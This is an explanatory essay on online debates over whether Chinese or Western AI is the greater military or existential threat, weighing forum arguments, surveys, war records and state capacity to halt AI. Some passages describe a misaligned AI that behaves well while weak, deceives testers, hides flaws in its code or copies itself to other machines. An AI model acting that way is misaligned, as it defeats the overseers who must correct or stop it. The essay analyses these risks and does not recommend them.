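# Are Chinese AI systems a greater military or existential threat than Western ones? The online debate and its evidence

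## What the question means and where it is argued

Writers on several English-language discussion sites disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) built in China would endanger the world more than advanced AI built in the United States and allied countries. Those who think it would usually cite what the ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might do with a dominant technology. Their opponents answer that American companies lead the field and are more likely to cause a disaster, or that an AI nobody can control would be equally deadly whichever country built it.

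Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. "Chinese AI" can mean four different things, and "threat" at least three.

### Four things called "Chinese AI"

A model is a large file of numbers produced by training. The developer is the company that trained it, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. The Chinese state is a separate party, which includes ministries, security services and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The user is whoever runs the model. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose numbers anyone can download and run on their own machines, so the user may be a hospital, a criminal or the PLA. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and that the American company Anysphere built the main model for its Cursor coding tool on a base model from Moonshot.

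A model counts as Chinese if a company based in China developed it, and as Western if its developer is in the United States or an allied country, regardless of where the model runs or who uses it.

American officials often treat the four as one. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) opens the text by comparing the models to Huawei and ZTE, whose network equipment Congress later paid to remove, and by warning about technology developed under the CCP's authority. The findings that follow cover quite different things: how widely American firms use the models and why, how far Chinese developers extracted capabilities from American models, whether the Chinese state spreads open weights to make other countries dependent, and whether the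 models behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. "Extraction" mostly means distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Evidence of distillation is relevant to the developer's conduct, but it does not show that the resulting model hides anything or how the PLA uses it.

The same difficulty arises in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, where US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent speaks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The danger may lie in the model's training, in the developer's decision to release it, or simply in the attacker, who could be anywhere. In the US as in China, a company, its model, its customers and the government are separate from one another and from the country's people.

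### Three kinds of threat

An existential threat is a threat of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The most familiar danger from AI is military. AI may help a state attack or coerce others through cyberattacks, better weapons or quicker command decisions. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has tried to use AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. Such harm can fall well short of extinction, although a war between nuclear powers might not.

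Loss of control is a different danger. A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. If it were also far more capable than people, its developers might be unable to correct it or switch it off, and everyone would be in danger, including the country that built it. The developer's nationality then matters only indirectly, through how carefully the developer works and whether a government would step in.

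Authoritarian lock-in, by contrast, requires an AI that does what its owner wants. Repressive governments have always depended on workers' labour and on soldiers, police and officials who could refuse orders. AI that replaced these people would end that dependence and could make such a government permanent.

Which threat a person argues about therefore depends largely on how hard they think it is to keep AI under control. The blog post *Beating China to ASI* (2025) asks who benefits if the United States develops superintelligent AI faster than China. It sets aside at the start the case in which AI kills everybody whichever country builds it, so it mostly compares the AI's possible owners.

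One person can also rank the two countries differently on each kind of threat. The writer who opens the LessWrong thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?* expects that governments will at some point have to shut down profitable and popular AI projects, and doubts that the United States would do it. Someone who shares that doubt could be more afraid of losing control of American AI, more afraid of Chinese AI being used to impose a permanent dictatorship, and unsure about war. A commenter in another thread, *About the US vs. China argument*, thinks the United States is more willing to go to war than China, but wonders whether that reflects anything more than greater American power.

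The replies to the question about "x risk" (existential risk) show that the reasons are hard to keep separate. One participant attributed perhaps two fifths of the harm of a Chinese win to a higher risk of takeover by misaligned AI, and three fifths to a worse far future if no such takeover happened. The participant added that China is most likely to win when the race is close, and a close race probably makes both sides hurry, so some of the extra takeover risk may come from the close race rather than from China. Another participant had heard the same people cite takeover in one setting and Chinese values in another, and suspected them of choosing whichever reason would persuade. Someone else said this did not match their experience.

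Another reply disputed the choice itself, on the grounds that hardly anyone ever decides whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) will appear in America or in China. A more realistic decision, according to the reply, is whether China reaches AGI six to twelve months after the United States or three to six.

### Ahead in what, and by how much

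Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Training and running them takes computing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that compute is the main determinant of a model's quality. This is the reasoning behind US export controls, which limit Chinese users' ability to buy or access advanced chips. Alexander treats the application of AI as a separate level of the contest, and thinks this is the level China is most likely to dominate, given its record in manufacturing and infrastructure.

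A claim that one country is "ahead" therefore needs a measure. For models, the usual measure is the capability lag, the number of months between a leading model's release and the release of a rival that matches it on a stated test. Even an agreed number might not settle much. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would let the United States slow down and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks talk of China "catching up" mixes frontier capability with other matters and often mistakes ambitions for achievements.

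Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual work. But Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) explains that President Trump and his officials now use "superintelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general. An official statement about "SI" in the armed forces may therefore be about ordinary software.

The older meaning matters for the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no rival could resist its holder. The argument depends on recursive self-improvement. An AI system good enough at AI research designs a better successor, the successor improves itself even faster, and a head start of a few months grows into the equivalent of decades of technological progress. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander imagines going to sleep with China six months ahead and waking to find it has fusion power and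 starships. He doubts that present methods lead to such rapid progress, since compute is often the limiting resource. If he is right, a six-month lead is an ordinary advantage that a rival has time to respond to.

### The venues, and what a thread can show

LessWrong is a discussion site about reasoning and the risks of AI. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Most posts on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, get long comment threads in which many readers argue with him and with each other. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, runs Hacker News, where a broader group of programmers comments on links to news and product releases.

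A thread on any of these sites is good evidence that an argument exists and fair evidence of how well it withstands objections. It cannot show how common a view is, because commenters are self-selected and local custom affects what they write. One participant in *About the US vs. China argument* calls politics a "default-no" on LessWrong, which must discourage some comparisons of governments. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* calls its demographic data the "best view" of who uses the site, but its respondents are self-selected too.

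A thread also cannot establish a fact. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong post, collects confident statements that its author considers bad predictions, including that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing with the United States over AGI. The author picked the examples to make a point, so they do not show how often the site is wrong. One commenter agreed that people had wrongly thought Chinese AI too far behind to matter, and that its openness had surprised them. But the commenter objected that it was still only a theory that slowing down in the West is useless because China will not follow, as the author had also claimed. The discussion was useful for testing that inference, though events had already corrected the mistaken beliefs.

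The participants write in English, and few of them live in China. *EA Survey 2024*, by Elsey and Moss, found that 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States and 13.5% in the United Kingdom. According to a reply under the survey, low- and middle-income countries make up about 7% of the sample, and Brazil, India, China and the Philippines together account for about half of that, so China's share must be below about 3.5%. The survey covers the movement rather than the Forum's commenters specifically, but the imbalance is large enough to matter. Claims about what Chinese officials, engineers or citizens want mostly reach these sites second-hand.

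### A map of the positions

In 2026 a LessWrong commenter sorted people in the debate by their main concern. Some worry chiefly about entrenched power, because AI makes surveillance cheaper and will make coercion cheaper. The Chinese state is more authoritarian than the American one today, but some of this group fear the United States could go the same way, under a sitting government or after a coup. Others expect AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage, or at least a large military one, and reason that a CCP with such power would make the world more authoritarian. With suitably chosen probabilities, the two concerns together support racing whenever cooperation fails. The commenter finds that case sloppy and the idea of decisive advantage badly underexamined. A more conventional group, which includes many officials and investors, expects only gradual economic, industrial and military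 gains, and sees them as further reason to compete.

People who think advanced AI will be very hard to control draw the opposite conclusion, because the winner of the race would only be the first to lose control. The commenter guesses that this is the central view on LessWrong. Others believe it is mostly too late to prevent the technology, and work on agreed limits on its pace and defences against it.

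On this map, much of the disagreement about China stems from disagreement about AI. Someone who once expected efforts to control AI to succeed, and now expects them to fail, could change camps without learning anything new about either government. The map mostly leaves out worries about Chinese models already in use, such as hidden behaviour or help for hackers, which don't depend on any view about superintelligence.

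### From the 2023 pause letter to December 2026

- **March 2023:** An open letter calls for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.
- **July 2024:** niplav (2024), in *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, offers LessWrong a calculated case for racing.
- **November 2024:** A US congressional commission proposes a Manhattan Project for AI.
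- **January 2025:** DeepSeek releases its R1 model. Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, tells Trump in a full-page advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War", as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts.
- **July 2025:** Moonshot releases Kimi K2.
- **November 2025:** Alexander publishes *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*.
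- **September 2026:** Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier". Washington and Beijing agree to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
- **16 November 2026:** The US Commerce Department further restricts Chinese access to advanced chips, including rented chips abroad.
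- **19 November 2026:** Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen. Bessent says the next day that they agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions; VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this.
- **20 November 2026:** The two House chairmen publish their report on Chinese models.
- **22 November 2026:** Wang, by now Meta's chief AI officer, publishes an essay warning that humanity could lose control to superintelligence.
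- **30 November 2026:** Amodei and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, publish new essays on the risks, by the dating in DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*.
- **Early December 2026:** Senior Chinese AI figures reject the calls to slow down at a forum in Hong Kong. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* describes the current status of the US-China dialogue as unclear.

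## Arguments from values and history: who would use dominant AI worse

If a dominant AI reliably did what its owner wanted, the danger would come from the owner. People who accept this assumption disagree about what Chinese or American leaders would do once nobody could remove them, and about whether either country's history helps predict this.

### A utilitarian case for an American lead

In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, OscarD (2025) asks whether his support for the United States is more than personal attachment. OscarD is the EA Forum name of Oscar Delaney, who works on international AI governance and has much closer ties to America than to China. He judges a future by the welfare of everyone in it, which could include trillions of beings because dominant AI might bring control of outer space as well as the Earth. He notes that anyone who values democracy or human rights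 for their own sake should view CCP rule more negatively than he does.

He thinks several common objections to the CCP matter less over the long run by this standard. He calls the persecution of minorities such as Tibetans and Uyghurs deeply tragic, but he expects nearly everyone in a CCP-led future to be culturally Han Chinese, so the suffering of minorities in this century would be a tiny part of the total. This reasoning is uncomfortable, since one reason he expects so few minorities is that the state may have brutally assimilated them. It also assumes that a government with unlimited power would not find new groups to persecute.

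OscarD reasons that rulers police speech because they fear losing power. If everyone knew that a revolt against an AI-equipped government could not succeed, its leaders would have less reason to worry about protest. Tiny drones could disable anyone who attempted serious violence, and the government could let everyone else say what they liked. He has doubts, since authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control even when they were secure, and free speech that cannot change anything may not contribute much to a good life. He tentatively guesses that people would have somewhat more personal freedom than Chinese citizens have now.

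He makes a similar argument about economic stagnation. Centrally planned economies have innovated more slowly than liberal democracies, and one explanation is that no planner can use information held by millions of people as well as a market does. A superintelligence might be able to, and would probably avoid a catastrophe like the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign, which ended in famine. For these reasons, he expects fairly high average welfare under the CCP.

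OscarD's objection is that a fairly good future could still fall far short of an excellent one, and that the gap would be enormous across a civilisation that fills the universe. The best futures may depend on moral ideas that hardly anyone holds today. In recent centuries people have extended their concern to peasants, women, ethnic minorities and animals, and he believes that most of these changes began in the West. He thinks a liberal society with many competing opinions is more likely to keep making such changes than a country where one or a few party leaders hold all the power. If there is a moral truth, it will probably look odd to people of any present ideology. If there isn't, he still expects an open process to produce results that more people would accept.

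He attributes the difference to the CCP's system of government rather than to Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal. Separately, he expects a Chinese lead to mean less effort to prevent AI takeover. He wants to keep denying China compute and wants more people in China to work on AI safety and moral questions.

The case depends heavily on the claim about moral innovation, and the evidence for that claim is thin. When a reader asked for a citation for the claim that moral philosophy is stronger in the West, OscarD answered that it was "more vibes-based". He hears much more about cutting-edge science from China than about cutting-edge philosophy, though he admits that what he hears has a heavy Western slant. He also cites a ranking of charitable giving in which China came last of 24 countries, at 0.03% of GDP against 1.44% for the United States, but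 puts little weight on it. A commenter, Joseph Chu, explained that many Chinese people expect families or the government to do what charities do in the West. Overall, OscarD is fairly confident that an American-led future would be better by his own values, but quite unsure by how much.

### The replies

One commenter found the analysis static, since the outlook of China's leaders has changed drastically several times in the past century and powerful AI would presumably change it again. OscarD answered that the owner of a superintelligence could also use it to fix their own values in place. If that happened, a great deal would depend on which leaders held power at the time and what they believed. Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that if power will be concentrated anyway, whether the few people in charge would use AI to become wiser matters more than whether their country was once a liberal democracy.

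Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long taken part in these debates, objects that OscarD considered only the Western ideas he liked. Longtermism and concern for animals are more common in the West, but so is the doctrine that some people deserve eternal punishment, which has far more adherents than either. An AI that faithfully carried out its owners' wishes would carry out any wish for such punishment too. Dai also doubts that Western government would survive the arrival of such AI. He fears that Western subcultures might break away into self-sufficient communities or space colonies with vast computing power and their own rules. He is torn, and may slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future despite his family's history with the party, though he regards both futures as incredibly risky.

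His second, more damaging point is that OscarD's preference for an American lead depends on American pluralism lasting, and the same technology that would entrench the CCP could end it. When another commenter raised democratic backsliding in the United States, OscarD agreed that the risk was real and that AI could make it worse, but answered that a risk of losing democracy is better than already being an autocracy. This is a reasonable argument for some preference, but how strong that preference should be depends on the size of the risk, which he doesn't estimate.

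Chu's main argument was that the CCP, which is at least nominally communist, might be more inclined than the United States to distribute the gains from AI equally, if AI made that possible. Under American capitalism, Chu argued, a few company heads could end up owning everything while everyone else lived on an allowance that the owners could withdraw. Chu conceded that the CCP might also keep the gains for itself. OscarD replied that states tend to look after people who are economically useful, and that once AI does the work, citizens without votes have little left to bargain with. He thought the CCP would probably still provide for its citizens, but he would be more surprised if the United States let its people fall into deprivation. Neither offered the most obvious evidence, which is how each government treats people who cannot work.

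Participants in the thread did correct one factual claim. One noted that China ranks 68th of 147 countries in the World Happiness Report, scoring 5.9 out of 10, against 6.0 for South Korea and 6.7 for Taiwan. Chu responded that China had come top in a 2023 survey by the polling firm Ipsos. Someone then pointed out that Ipsos surveyed people only online, which leaves out much of the poorer half of China's population, whereas the World Happiness Report uses telephone and face-to-face interviews. Chu accepted this and revised his view of how well the CCP has served its people's welfare.

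### Who would want to build hell

In February 2026 David Althaus replied to Wei Dai's remark about eternal punishment with survey results from *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. He and Clare Harris had surveyed people in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia for the essay. The survey included the statement that if hell didn't exist, "we should create it" to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever, and two others about building or having a system to make people who deserve it feel unbearable pain forever.

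Because people often answer such questions carelessly, the researchers counted respondents only if they agreed with a statement, separately chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserved it. Of 3,082 people surveyed, 1,084 passed the quality checks. Among those, about 16 to 19% of Chinese respondents met all three conditions, depending on the statement, compared with about 10 to 14% of Americans. Althaus concluded that if the results held up, eternal punishment would be a reason to worry about a China-led future rather than an American one.

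Dai was suspicious of the data because a table showed a quarter of Chinese respondents saying that at least 58% of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever, which he considered too crazy to be true. Althaus explained that the table included people who had failed the attention checks. Without them, the top quarter of Chinese respondents put the deserving share at 10% or more. Dai then argued that if so many Chinese participants had been careless, the answers of those who passed were probably noisier too. Harris replied that someone clicking at random would be very unlikely to meet the criteria of the combined measure, and that the share who met them barely changed when she removed all the attention checks.

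Her defence holds against random clicking. Someone choosing at random would agree with a given statement three times in seven and pick "Forever" one time in eleven, so about 4% would qualify, far fewer than 16%. But "Forever" was the last option, and people who habitually choose the end of a scale would qualify much more often.

Recruitment is a more serious problem. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports that the American and British respondents came from the recruitment site Prolific, and the Chinese respondents from Positly. Of the Americans on Prolific, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with about 14% in an American sample from Positly, which is much closer to the national share. The American figure may therefore understate how many Americans want a hell. Split evenly among the six countries, the 1,084 respondents would come to about 180 each, too few to establish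 a gap of five or six percentage points with much confidence. The survey weakens the case for Dai's generalisation about Western doctrine, but it does not show that Chinese people are more vindictive. It shows even less about the CCP's leaders, who were not surveyed.

### Would a dominant China attack?

Panickssery, in *China Derangement Syndrome*, a 2026 post on LessWrong and on his own blog, asks whether China would try to dominate anyone in the first place. Arjun Panickssery quotes politicians, investors and AI executives on the need to beat China, and complains that they slide between three different fears:

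- **Conquest:** China overthrows Western governments, perhaps as part of taking over the world.
- **Prestige:** A richer and more admired China leads much of the world to copy its government and culture, as many countries have copied America's.
- **Entrenchment:** AI makes the Chinese government impossible to overthrow, whereas an American lead would have let the United States replace it.

Panickssery thinks most of the quotations are about a fear of conquest, which he considers unfounded. He treats entrenchment as a loss only for people who want to overthrow the Chinese government by force, and he reads Dario Amodei's warning about AI-enabled autocracies this way. A LessWrong commenter thought he had misread Amodei, and the quotation supports the commenter. Amodei is worried about authoritarian lock-in, which would harm China's own citizens even if China never attacked anyone and no foreign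 army had planned to rescue them.

Panickssery cites China's record as evidence against the idea that it would pursue conquest. He claims that China has never attacked a country it does not border, has never tried to overthrow a foreign government covertly, and is the only nuclear power to promise unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons first. China has settled nearly all its land border disputes in central and south-east Asia by compromise, often accepting the smaller share. He also draws on Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, who contrasted an American belief in a duty to spread American principles with a Chinese sense of superiority that does not involve converting others.

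Both absolute claims are false. LessWrong commenters pointed out that the Ming admiral Zheng He attacked a kingdom in Sri Lanka in the fifteenth century. Under Mao, China armed and trained communist rebels in Burma, Thailand and elsewhere in south-east Asia. Later in the same post, Panickssery makes the more defensible claim that China has "almost no history" of secretly backing palace coups. His figures are more accurate, with one large exception.

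| Measure | China | United States | How it holds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military spending, share of GDP | 1.7% | 3.4% | About right, but China's economy is so large that it is still the world's second-biggest military spender |
| Foreign aid, share of GDP | 0.07% | 1.2% | The American figure is about five times too high |
| Military bases abroad | 1 | Over 700 | The American total includes many small sites; China also uses a naval facility in Cambodia |
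| Mutual-defence treaties | 1 (North Korea) | NATO and several Asian allies | Right |
| Residents born abroad | 0.1% | 15% | About right, but weak evidence about aggression |

American aid has been around a quarter of one per cent of GDP, not 1.2%, which would be over $300 billion a year. The mistake may come from aid's share of the federal budget, which is close to 1.2%. The correct figure makes the contrast in aid smaller, but the contrast in bases and alliances remains very large.

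### Neighbours, Taiwan and the wars since 1949

Commenters objected most to the word "non-bordering". A state that wanted to conquer the world would sensibly start with its neighbours, and China has fourteen by land while the United States has two. The test therefore leaves out most of the wars that China was ever in a position to fight.

China has fought several wars. One commenter listed those in Korea (1950–1953) and against India (1962), the Soviet Union (1969) and Vietnam (1979). Smaller clashes followed, including one with Vietnam over reefs in the South China Sea in 1988 and one with India in the Himalayas in 2020. Using figures from Google's Gemini chatbot, the commenter put deaths in the four wars at roughly 400,000 to 670,000 and thought this was about half the toll of America's wars over the same period. Another participant cited much higher Wikipedia figures for the American wars: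 2.5 to 4 million deaths in Korea, 1.5 to 3 million in Vietnam, and 1 to 4 million in the war on terror.

These totals are not comparable, because the Chinese one seems to count mostly soldiers while the American one includes civilians. The Chinese total also includes only a fraction of the deaths in the Korean War, in which the two countries fought each other. If all the deaths in that war are counted for both countries, China's wars killed a little over 2.5 to 4 million people and America's killed 5 to 11 million, or two to three times as many. Neither calculation accounts for who started each war. The difference in timing is clearer, since nearly all the deaths in China's total date from before 1954, while America's continue into this century.

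Panickssery's post does not mention Taiwan, which made several readers suspicious. He replied in the discussion that the dispute over Taiwan is no threat to the West and is close to an internal matter. Another participant explained that Beijing has never accepted that the civil war is over and sees Taiwan as part of China. Someone else thought China had been more cautious there because so much of the world's chip manufacturing is on the island. Beijing may well see Taiwan as an internal matter, but an invasion would be just as dangerous, since the United States might fight to prevent it and AI depends on the island's chips. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls China's territorial ambitions potentially satiable because they concern land it claims on historical grounds, but cautions that nobody knows whether it would stop there. One LessWrong commenter, who broadly liked the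 post, put the chance that China would go on to try to annex parts of the Russian Far East at 70%, and some Japanese islands at 40%, but did not explain how they arrived at either number.

An inward-looking government may still threaten other countries, because worries about control at home can lead to aggression abroad. An article in Asia Times suggests that Mao intervened in Korea largely because he feared that his new government would not survive the political pressure of an American ally on its border. It adds that China has built on disputed land in Bhutan to punish that country for sheltering Tibetan refugees.

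Governments also kill outside wars between states. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian governments, 30% to authoritarian ones and under 3% to democracies. The count includes killings at home, and Mao's government is among the worst cases. It excludes accidental famines, and the essay doesn't adjust for how few people lived in democracies for much of the period. Even so, the difference is large enough to support a general preference for democratic owners of AI. It is weaker evidence about the present CCP, which is far less violent than it was under Mao.

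### Restraint, or only weakness

Panickssery raises the most serious difficulty with his own argument, which is that China may have been restrained because it had no navy capable of anything else. In 1895 a European might have dismissed American industrial growth because the United States had almost no army and had hardly left its own continent, but soon afterwards America was taking over other countries' empires.

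A LessWrong commenter compared this to a problem in AI safety. A clever system that wants power will behave well until it is strong enough not to, so its good behaviour while weak proves little. Chinese leaders after Deng Xiaoping followed a policy commonly summed up as hiding one's strength and biding one's time. Another commenter observed that avoiding war has served China extremely well for decades, so a government that was merely selfish and sensible would have done the same. A reader commenting on Panickssery's own copy of the post argued that China obviously would take over the world if it alone had superintelligence and could do so with almost no downside.

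All of this applies equally to the United States and any other country. The closest historical precedent is a counterexample. As Panickssery pointed out, only the United States had nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, and it did not use them to defeat the Soviet Union. But it had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army was strong enough that a war would have brought heavy losses. A monopoly on superintelligence might remove both obstacles.

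Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean diplomat, takes a middle position in *Is China Expansionist?*, published by National Defense University Press. He calls "benevolent great power" an oxymoron and thinks it would be naive to rule out a militarily expansionist China, but argues that a state can become more assertive without becoming more aggressive. The distinction matters here because dominant AI would give China many ways to get what it wanted without an invasion. One LessWrong commenter imagined China selling total surveillance to friendly dictators, and thought the people living under it would find the result hard to tell from conquest.

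The historical record counts against the idea that China is unusually eager to invade distant countries, but it gives very little information about how China or the United States would act if no one could resist it.

### The contest for admiration

Panickssery says little about prestige, but there is recent evidence on it. Pew Research Center (2026) found that people in most of 36 countries now view China more favourably than the United States. In the twenty countries that Pew has polled every year since 2023, median confidence in Xi Jinping is ten points higher than in Donald Trump, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Now Outranks the United States in Global Favorability*. Gallup had already found a similar shift. In *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, Ray, Vigers and Ritter reported that median approval in 2025 was 36% for China's leadership and 31% for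 America's. Disapproval was 37% for China and 48% for the United States.

Most of the change came from a fall in approval of American leadership, which had been 39% a year earlier, while approval of China's rose by only four points. China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, reported Gallup's finding that median approval of American leadership in the NATO countries had fallen to 21%. Gallup did its 2025 polling before the war with Iran began in February 2026.

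The results make it hard to claim that the rest of the world wants an American victory, but they do not show that it would choose Chinese rule. The Standard's *China overtakes the United States in global favorability* reports that the United States still leads on respect for personal freedoms, although by less than before, and that Trump still inspires more confidence than Xi in countries neighbouring China, except in South Korea, where the two are level. People in these countries have the most reason to think about Chinese power. Opinion also changes quickly, which makes it a poor guide to who should hold permanent power. Hung (2026), in *A Swing from Fear to Fantasy of China is Happening Again*, recalls that only two years earlier many Western politicians and experts had decided that China's model of development had failed.

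### Dominant AI in American hands

Those who argue for an American victory usually concede that the winner would become dominant. Nonzero's *Winning the AI race could be bad* describes the most common argument for acceleration as the need to beat China to a threshold that would give either country hegemonic power. That raises the questions of who in America would hold that power and whether anyone could take it back.

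*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that the risk of a coup carried out with AI may be especially acute in the United States, where a few companies control the most advanced systems and some of their leaders have shown erratic judgement or questionable character.

*Beating China to ASI* considers several possibilities, including one person controlling a single all-powerful AI. In that case, the author expects few of the plausible candidates in either country to submit to voters, so the outcome would depend on whether that person is a psychopath. A secure and ordinarily decent ruler would gain little by hurting people and, with superhuman advice, could help them while giving up almost nothing. The author thinks possible leaders differ much more within each country than between the two.

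The post also suggests that democracy might not last. On one theory, Western elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared strikes and revolution. AI workers are unlikely to strike and military drones are unlikely to join a revolt, so elites might take the vote back. The author would then expect about equally authoritarian results from either country, with a slightly better culture in America. If instead money and foreign manipulation came to decide elections, the author would weakly prefer China to be first, because its professional elite would be harder to manipulate. The author would clearly prefer the United States only if AI left both governments much as they are, which the author considers the least likely outcome. Overall, the author slightly prefers an American developer.

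The argument's weak point is its confidence about leaders' character. The author gave Deng Xiaoping as an example of a fairly non-psychopathic leader, and a commenter replied that Deng had approved the 1989 crackdown on the Tiananmen protesters. The commenter added that the freedoms Deng allowed also helped the party survive. Leaders who have always needed other people's cooperation have had reasons to seem moderate, so their conduct does not show what they would do without that need. The same problem weakens the argument from China's peaceful record.

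Another commenter on that post defended the American side by pointing to who can become a citizen. The US naturalises nearly a million people a year from all over the world, while China grants citizenship to almost no one outside the Chinese diaspora. An AI built to serve the Chinese nation might therefore serve one ethnic group, whereas an American one would at least start from a nation that outsiders can join. This is one of the better arguments for people who are neither American nor Chinese, though being able to join a nation is different from having rights while outside it. In the discussion of Panickssery's post, a Russian emigrant had objected when Anthropic said it would not support mass *domestic* surveillance. Several Americans, some of them employees of AI companies, told him he should mind less about the United States watching him.

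## Which government would stop a dangerous system

A ruler's character matters less if the AI does not obey its ruler. The outcome then depends on whether somebody notices the problem in time and has the power and the will to switch the system off. Developers may hesitate to abandon a product worth billions of dollars, so people who expect control to fail often look to governments to step in. Some of them think the government they trust least has an advantage in stopping a dangerous system.

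### The Party's selfish reason for caution

Victor Shih, a political scientist who studies China's leadership, thinks the Chinese Communist Party wants a way to stop everything because it is very afraid that somebody, abroad or in its own ranks, will use AI to usurp its power. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he cited a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos by Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of cybersecurity. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China must invest in AI but could not go all out before it knew what the brakes were. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, also reported that one of China's top seven officials had warned at Davos of unrestrained competition in AI.

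Shih predicted that the Party would choose people, both in government agencies and in companies that use AI, to "put their foot on the brake". Patel objected that the government had so far welcomed stronger AI enthusiastically and had encouraged the big technology companies to adopt DeepSeek's model. Shih agreed that the government wants the technology and will spend heavily on it. But he was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could already shut down its AI, since every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this.

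A 2026 LessWrong post applies Shih's account to superintelligence. Its author, a citizen of an American ally, had accepted the usual view that a repressive party must not win, but Shih's account raised doubts. The author argues that the more preoccupied with power one believes the CCP to be, the more one can trust it to deal with an AI that escapes control, because such a party would see a data centre full of artificial geniuses as an invasion. The author asks whether anyone who thinks a rogue superintelligence is far more likely than an obedient one should want China to lead, and ends up much more ambivalent about who should win. The author concedes that nobody could stop a sufficiently capable rogue AI, so the argument applies only while a system is still weak enough to switch off.

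But Shih was talking mainly about people who might use AI against the Party. When Patel asked what would make officials shut down an AI system, he gave the example of one producing material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A misaligned system could give the approved answer to every political question while hiding a flaw in the code it wrote or copying itself to another machine, and officials watching for dissent would have no reason to intervene.

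In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, expressed the fear that Shih describes. According to Samm Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين*, Chen wrote of a "cognitive war" that directly threatens China's political and ideological security, and warned that hostile forces could use AI to invent political rumours. Sacks, who works at the American think tank New America, does not think this fear explains all of Chinese policy.

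A team that can stop a chatbot for political reasons could also stop it for other reasons, so these controls might still be useful, but they wouldn't affect copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. A commenter under the LessWrong post suggested that the CCP might use AI to enforce party loyalty and ideological conformity, perhaps better than human officials can. If the Party came to depend on AI for this, its wish to stay in power would give it a reason to keep the system running.

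### Signs of restraint, and Chernobyl

The post offers evidence that Beijing already puts other goals ahead of speed. Chinese courts have protected workers whose employers replaced them with AI, and the government has publicised the rulings. Companies gain less from AI if they cannot dismiss the workers it replaces, so the rulings should reduce demand for it. China has also refused Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington was willing to let it buy. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with $56 billion added for Chinese government funding, the highest estimate the post cites, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of American private investment.

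The author admits that the rulings may mean less than they seem to from outside. They do show that the state will impose costs on business to avoid unrest. Sacks links the rulings to the Party's need to look responsive, and mentions the taxi drivers in Wuhan who protested when Baidu introduced driverless cabs. Such protests are easy to notice, but a model that has begun to deceive its testers causes none until something goes wrong. The investment figures are weaker evidence, because Chinese companies might spend far more if they could get the chips and the capital.

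*AI 2027*, a widely read fictional forecast from 2025, has the US government act only after a whistleblower leaks a memo about a misaligned model. In its happier ending, an oversight committee slows the work down. The LessWrong author finds this a believable picture of Washington, and thinks that ending is close to normal practice in China, where the state is already deeply involved in AI development. The claim about China goes too far. The post says the CCP "seemingly" plans to put monitors in all the relevant agencies and companies, but this was Shih's prediction, not an announced policy. Someone with the authority to shut off a service also may not be able to tell whether a model is misaligned.

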